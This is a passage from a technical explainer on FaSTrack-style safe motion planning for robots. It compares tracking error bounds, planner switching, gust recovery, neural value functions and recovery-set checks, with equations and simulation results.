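Even stopping is not always safe when obstacles move. A person may walk into a hovering quadrotor, and the path behind it may no longer be clear. The planning algorithm can account for moving obstacles if their future paths are known, and FaSTrack's bound still applies. The robot has to predict how people will move. In Fridovich-Keil's dissertation, it assigns probabilities to a pedestrian's future positions and spreads them more widely when the pedestrian departs from its model. The examples use a collision threshold of 1%. The tracking guarantee still holds, but avoiding the person depends on the quality of the prediction.

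### When a gust exceeds the assumed bound

If a gust pushes the robot out of its invariant set, it enters a larger level set of the value function. The original safety controller keeps it within that larger set as long as the wind returns to its assumed limits, but doesn't guarantee that it will return to the smaller one. The robot would therefore have to enlarge obstacles by the larger set's bound from then on, and it may already be too close to an obstacle for that.

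Gong, Li and Herbert (2024), in *Safe Returning FaSTrack with Robust Control Lyapunov-Value Functions*, replace the value function with one that rewards a quick return. Let $\ell(r)$ again measure the tracking error and let $c$ be its smallest guaranteed bound. The new function is

$$V_\gamma(r)=\sup_{\text{point, wind}}\ \inf_{\text{robot}}\ \sup_{t\ge 0}\ e^{\gamma t}\big(\ell(r(t))-c\big).$$

The factor $e^{\gamma t}$ makes an error more costly the longer it lasts. If $V_\gamma(r)$ is finite, the robot can therefore guarantee that

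$$\ell(r(t))-c\ \le\ V_\gamma(r)\,e^{-\gamma t}.$$

With $\gamma=1$ per second, this limit on the excess error falls by 63% every second. With $\gamma=0$, the formula gives the ordinary FaSTrack function. The TEB is the same for every $\gamma$. The user chooses the rate, but the robot may be unable to achieve a high rate from some states. *Robust Control Lyapunov-Value Functions for Nonlinear Disturbed Systems* (Gong and Herbert, 2024) shows that the same computation yields the region from which the robot can return at the chosen rate. Raising $\gamma$ can only shrink this region.

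Returning to the plan after a gust does not help if an obstacle is in the way, but the algorithm can move the point on the plan because it exists only in software. The algorithm measures the distance $D$ from the robot to the nearest obstacle and takes the largest level set of $V_\gamma$ that fits in a ball of radius $D/2$, or the TEB if even that is too large. It enlarges the obstacles by this region, then looks for positions for the point that are outside the enlarged obstacles and put the robot's relative state within the region. It moves the point to the position nearest the goal and replans from there. The radius is $D/2$ so that the robot stays closer to the point than the point is to the obstacle, even though the error may grow briefly before it shrinks.

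The same mechanism can speed the robot up. When the sensor detects no obstacles, the algorithm moves the point ahead, as if a gust had blown the robot backwards. The robot accelerates to catch up and can exceed the planner's speed limit while staying within its own control limits.

Gong and colleagues prove that the robot remains safe unless the gust pushes it into a state from which a collision is inevitable. The proof assumes that the algorithm can find a suitable new position for the point, but close to a wall there may be none. For example, a gust might leave the one-dimensional robot with the 1 m/s planner at rest 0.3 m from a wall. The point has to be at least 0.67 m from the wall, and so at least 0.37 m from the robot, but a robot at rest is in the invariant set only if it is within 0.34 m of the point. No position satisfies both conditions, even though the robot could back away from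 the wall. There would be a suitable position with the 0.5 m/s planner, whose bound is 0.17 m, so combining this method with the 2018 meta-planner might help.

Herbert and colleagues tested the method in simulation on the ten-dimensional quadrotor, with a planner limited to 0.5 m/s in each dimension. The offline computation assumed no wind, but the simulation included gusts that suddenly displaced the quadrotor and, in one set of runs, also changed its velocity. Each result below gives the share of 40 runs that ended in a collision and the average navigation time.

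| Gusts affecting | Original FaSTrack | 2018 meta-planner | Safe Returning FaSTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no gusts) | 0%, 96 s | 0%, 77 s | 0%, 81 s |
| Position | 85%, 102 s | 88%, 70 s | 0%, 115 s |
| Position and velocity | 89%, 101 s | 90%, 73 s | 0%, 121 s |

The researchers placed the gusts where they were likely to cause crashes, so the older methods' collision rates are higher than they would be in ordinary wind. With uniformly random gusts, both older methods collided in under 10% of runs. None of these crashes contradicts Proposition 1, because every gust exceeded the assumed limit of zero. In a separate illustration with an eight-dimensional quadrotor and a two-dimensional planner, Safe Returning FaSTrack recovered after an unexpected gust, but the 2018 meta-planner crashed, as did model predictive control, which repeatedly optimises the robot's controls over a short stretch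 of the future.

The paper reports a speed gain of up to 20% over original FaSTrack from moving the plan ahead, which roughly matches the drop from 96 s to 81 s. The 2018 meta-planner was faster still in calm air, at 77 s. With gusts, Safe Returning FaSTrack took 115 to 121 s, partly because it stopped to replan after each disturbance.

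## What the tests showed and how later methods reduce the caution

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues tested the meta-planner in simulation and on a real quadrotor, using the paper's six-variable quadrotor model (position and velocity in three dimensions) for both. In the first version of the paper, the quadrotor can tilt by up to 0.1 radians, and its thrust can produce 7.81 to 11.81 m/s² of upward acceleration, which is gravity plus or minus 2 m/s². With these limits and no disturbances, the one-dimensional formula gives a TEB of 1.02 m horizontally and 0.5 m vertically for a planner limited to 1 m/s per axis. The researchers calculated the bounds and controllers from closed-form solutions, so they skipped the offline grid computation.

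### One simulation and one flight

In the simulation, the quadrotor flew among spherical obstacles that it could detect only within sensor range. The researchers ran the same simulation with the safety controller and with a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard controller that minimises a weighted sum of squared tracking errors and control effort. The quadrotor left the TEB close to an obstacle with the LQR but stayed inside it with the safety controller. A standard LQR takes no account of the limits on tilt and thrust, so it isn't designed to prepare the robot for a sharp turn in the plan. The result confirms in a more detailed model what the speed-matching controller showed in one dimension, that the margin holds only when the robot uses the controller that comes with it.

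For the hardware test, the researchers flew a Crazyflie 2.0, a palm-sized quadrotor. An infrared motion capture system measured its position and orientation about 235 times a second, and a computer sent it commands by radio 100 times a second. The Crazyflie stayed well within the TEB throughout the recorded flight, including when it switched planners. The first version of the paper describes the obstacles as virtual.

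The flight is useful evidence on one premise of the safety proof, that the six-variable model is close enough to the real machine. The model ignores the time a quadrotor takes to tilt, but the real one still stayed within the bound. It had plenty of room to spare, though, because the planned path led towards a goal and was not chosen to get away from the quadrotor. A harder test would use a plan that reverses at the worst moment. Motion capture also supplied nearly perfect position measurements, and the obstacles were virtual, so the flight did not test whether the robot could recognise real ones.

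Neither test exercised the hardest part of the switching method. For this quadrotor model, the SSB equals the TEB, so the robot never needed extra room to slow down and the backtracking check could not fail. A car-like robot would have been a harder test.

### How much time switching saves

"Planning, Fast and Slow" (2018) shows that a robot can change planners safely in flight. It doesn't compare the robot's time to the goal with that of single-planner FaSTrack, so it doesn't measure how much time switching saves. It also doesn't report how many trials the researchers ran.

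Two comparisons come from Herbert's later group at the University of California, San Diego. The first uses the gust-free quadrotor runs from Safe Returning FaSTrack. For the second, Jeong and colleagues simulated a car and averaged the results over 20 runs. They also included model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which has no safety guarantee. It simulates many random control sequences and steers by an average weighted towards the best-scoring ones.

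| Method | Runs that reached the goal | Runs with a collision | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaSTrack with one planner | 100% | 0% | 37.31 s |
| 2018 meta-planner | 100% | 0% | 30.11 s |
| Parameterized FaSTrack | 100% | 0% | 22.47 s |
| MPPI | 65% | 35% | 10.94 s |

The meta-planner cut the travel time by 19% here and by 20% in the gust-free quadrotor runs. The two figures are probably this close partly by luck, since the saving depends on the map. In open space a single fast planner does just as well, and where every gap is narrow the robot has to fly slowly throughout. The safety guarantees still slow the robot down. MPPI, which lacks them, took less than half as long as the fastest FaSTrack variant but crashed in about a third of its runs.

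### Choosing the speed continuously

Parameterized FaSTrack replaces the list of planners with a continuous range of speeds. The offline computation treats the planner's maximum speed, $\beta$, as an additional state variable that never changes, so one solution contains the TEB and the safety controller for every speed in the range. The additional variables would require much more computation on a grid, so Jeong and colleagues use DeepReach, a neural network that learns the value function by training to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation at sampled states. Training took about ten and a half hours on one graphics processor for the car, which has four state variables and two speed parameters, and about 14 hours for a quadrotor with ten state variables and three speed parameters.

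Online, the algorithm plans a path around obstacles enlarged by the smallest TEB, the one for the lowest speed. At every step it then measures the distance $D$ from the robot to the nearest obstacle and picks the highest speed whose TEB fits within a radius of $D/2$. If even the smallest TEB is too large for that, the robot uses the lowest speed. With the one-dimensional bound $b^2/a$, the rule gives

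$$b=\sqrt{\frac{aD}{2}}.$$

The illustrative quadrotor from the one-dimensional example, with $a\approx1.48$ m/s², could plan at 1 m/s when the nearest obstacle is 1.35 m away and at 0.86 m/s when it is 1 m away. A robot with only a 1 m/s planner and a 0.5 m/s planner cannot plan at speeds between those two.

This rule can be more cautious than the 2018 method. The meta-planner lets the illustrative quadrotor fly at 1 m/s along a path that passes 0.7 m from an obstacle, because the TEB at that speed is 0.67 m. Under the new rule, a robot on the same path would slow to about 0.72 m/s as it passed the obstacle. Jeong and colleagues attribute their method's shorter times to the robot's ability to adapt at every step, whereas the meta-planner assigns one planner to a whole segment.

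Parameterized FaSTrack also doesn't use switching bounds. When the robot has to slow down, the algorithm checks whether it is already within the smaller invariant set around the nearest point of the path. If it isn't, the algorithm moves the planned point and replans. Safe Returning FaSTrack does the same after a gust, and both methods have the same weakness close to walls. In the quadrotor simulation, the algorithm never had to move the point.

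### Using what is known about the plan

The 2018 method and Parameterized FaSTrack both narrow the margin by slowing the robot down. Planner-aware FaSTrack narrows it at the same speed, by dropping the assumption that the plan may do anything. Sahraeekhanghah (2022), in *PA-FaSTrack*, a thesis supervised by FaSTrack's co-author Mo Chen, starts from the fact that algorithms such as RRT produce straight segments, which the point follows at constant speed. If one measures the robot's position in a frame that moves and turns with the point, the point has no choices left along a segment. The game then has only the wind as an opponent:

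$$\min_{u_s}\max_{d}\ \nabla V(r)\cdot \hat g(r,u_s,d).$$

At a corner the frame turns by an angle $\Delta\theta$, so the robot's relative state suddenly rotates the other way. The algorithm rotates the set of states the robot might be in and finds the smallest level set of $V$ that contains the result. That level set gives the margin for the next segment. Later turns are still undetermined while the planner builds the path, so it uses the worst-case turn at each corner, and the margins grow from one segment to the next. Each time the robot replans, the sequence of margins restarts from its measured state.

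School mechanics again gives a feel for the gain. Suppose a robot is exactly on its plan and moving with it at speed $b$ when the plan turns by $\Delta\theta$. Its velocity has to change by $2b\sin(\Delta\theta/2)$, and if it accelerates directly towards the new velocity, it ends up away from the plan by

$$\frac{2b^2\sin^2(\Delta\theta/2)}{a}.$$

At 1 m/s a turn of 30 degrees costs the illustrative quadrotor only 9 cm, compared with FaSTrack's standing margin of 0.67 m.

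Sahraeekhanghah tested the method on a simulated five-variable car following a plan at 1 m/s. The smallest bound fell from 4.8 m to 1.2 m, and the car drove through a gap between obstacles that the original method would have treated as closed. The offline computation took about six hours. The thesis gives these bounds in metres but defines the computed cost as the squared distance. If the figures are values of that cost, the actual distances are about 2.2 m and 1.1 m, and the margin shrank by half rather than three quarters.

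The narrower margin has a drawback that doesn't appear in the simulations. In the one-dimensional example, FaSTrack makes the robot trail its plan by $b^2/a$ so that it has room if the plan reverses. A planner-aware robot flies on the plan itself, so a reversal carries it $2b^2/a$ away, or 1.35 m at 1 m/s. This is twice FaSTrack's bound, which contradicts Sahraeekhanghah's argument that the new bounds can never exceed the original one. The 2018 safety proof relies on the plan being able to stop or reverse whenever replanning fails. Stopping needs less room than reversing, about 0.34 m, so a planner-aware robot that only ever stops in an emergency could use a margin roughly half of FaSTrack's. Sahraeekhanghah suggests combining the method with the 2018 meta-planner but compares it only with original FaSTrack.

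Shreyas Kousik, Ram Vasudevan and colleagues developed a different method, reachability-based trajectory design. They object to enlarging all obstacles uniformly, since a robot strays much further from its planned path in some manoeuvres than in others. Their method computes offline which positions the robot might pass through when it attempts each manoeuvre in a given family. Online, the robot discards every manoeuvre that might hit an obstacle and chooses among the rest. It can therefore use a gentle manoeuvre to pass through a gap too narrow for a sharp one. The offline computation relies on an assumed limit on how far the real robot departs from the simple model. Singh, Chen and colleagues point out in *Robust Tracking with Model Mismatch for Fast and Safe Planning* (2018) that a FaSTrack-style computation could supply this limit, so the two approaches can work together.

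### Bounds for models too large for a grid

Singh and colleagues' own contribution is a faster way to compute the TEB. They look for a polynomial $V$ and a polynomial controller such that, wherever $V(r)=1$, the controller makes $V$ decrease for every movement the plan is allowed. The robot then can't leave the region $V(r)\le1$. Proving such a condition means proving that certain polynomials are never negative, which is hard in general. It is much easier to check whether a polynomial is a sum of squares, as in

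$$x^2-2x+2=(x-1)^2+1,$$

and a sum of squares is never negative. The algorithm improves the controller while holding $V$ fixed, then improves $V$ while holding the controller fixed, and repeats.

For a five-variable car, the sums-of-squares method took 5 minutes and the grid method took about 25 hours, but the sums-of-squares position bound was about 0.2 m larger. The time saved matters for meta-planning, which needs a bound for each planner. Not counting any switching bounds, five planners for this car would take more than five days with the grid method and about 25 minutes with sums of squares. Sums of squares was a poor trade for a four-variable car, because it cut the computation from 5 minutes to 2 but raised the bound from 0.1 m to 0.3 m.

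Singh and colleagues also took under two hours to compute a bound for an eight-variable aeroplane model, which does not split into smaller problems and which the grid method cannot handle. At a planned speed of 6.5 m/s, the bound was 5.6 m forwards and backwards, 3.8 m to each side and 4.5 m up and down. In the simulation, the aeroplane flew among trees and buildings with this margin.

A polynomial bound can be larger than necessary, but the safety guarantee still holds because the sum-of-squares condition is sufficient for safety. However, the method replaces sines and cosines with polynomial approximations over a limited range of angles, so the proof strictly applies only to the approximated model. The formulation also does not include wind.

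Learning the value function with a neural network weakens the guarantee further. If the learned value is slightly too low at one place on the edge of the set, a worst-case plan can push the robot out of the set at that place. Jeong and colleagues found that DeepReach's bounds were larger than the grid method's where they compared the two, so the error was on the safe side. They leave a formal guarantee to future work.

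One remedy is to test the network by sampling. Muenprasitivej and Aksaray (2026), in *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability*, do this for a network that predicts the states from which a robot can still reach a safe region. They draw $N$ states at random from the predicted set, simulate the robot from each, and count the failures. If there are none, they can conclude that at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the set is unsafe, with confidence $1-\delta$, provided that

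$$(1-\epsilon)^N\le\delta.$$

Showing that at most 1% of the set is unsafe, with a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, requires 1,375 simulations without a failure. Unlike FaSTrack's guarantee, which covers every state in the set, this one allows some unsafe states. These may well lie near the edge of the set, where a robot in a tight space is likely to go.

Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, restricts the errors the network can make. The software computes the distance to the obstacles directly, and the network learns only how much to subtract from it to allow for the robot's motion. The subtracted amount can't be negative, so the network can't classify a detected obstacle as free space. It can still underestimate how much room a fast robot needs to stop. In simulations and on real ground and aerial robots, the method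 avoided collisions better than geometric and hand-designed alternatives.

### Checking for a way out

FaSTrack computes its tracking error bound offline without obstacles, so the bound is valid on any map. Some recent methods put the obstacles back into the computation and update it as the robot explores. *SCRAMPPI* (Srirangam, Jung and colleagues, 2026) cites FaSTrack but doesn't use a tracking error bound. It requires that the robot can reach a recovery target, such as a charging station, from every checked state along its plan, within a set time and without a collision. This resembles the earlier rule that an exploring robot must always have a route home.

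The planner is a form of MPPI, the fastest and least safe method in Jeong and colleagues' comparison. It simulates many random control sequences and rejects any that pass through a state from which the robot can't recover. It doesn't impose a fixed margin, so the robot may fly fast and close to an obstacle as long as it can still retreat. A graphics processor recomputes the set of recoverable states when the map changes. The software treats unobserved space as occupied, so in a static environment new observations can only add free space, and the previous set remains valid until the new one is ready. The planner runs 15 to 20 times a second.

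The check allows for worst-case disturbances during the retreat, while the ordinary plan assumes one predicted disturbance. Srirangam and colleagues caution that their numerical values are not exact certificates. The method also still relies on a grid, so it suits only small models, and their largest example has five dimensions.

Muenprasitivej and Aksaray replace the repeated grid computation with a network trained on 250 solved obstacle maps, which predicts a new recovery set when the robot detects an obstacle. An error bound returns in their safety check. The recovery policy replays a sequence of controls without correcting for disturbances, so the check has to allow for a drift of up to

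$$r(t)=\bar d\,t+\tfrac12 v_{\max}\bar d_\theta t^2,$$

where $\bar d$ limits the disturbance to the robot's velocity and $\bar d_\theta$ the disturbance to its turning rate. In their simulated example, with a top speed of 1 m/s and a recovery time of 8 s, the allowance grows to about 0.55 m. FaSTrack's safety controller keeps correcting the robot's course, so its bound doesn't grow with time.

The robot must also sense everything it could run into throughout the recovery, which takes a sensor range of about 8.2 m in this example. For the illustrative quadrotor at the same speed, FaSTrack needs about 3.3 m with a circular sensor and one second to replan. The robots differ, so the comparison is rough, but most of the gap arises because the robot must sense 8 s of travel ahead with the first method, and only one second of travel plus the width of the TEB with FaSTrack.
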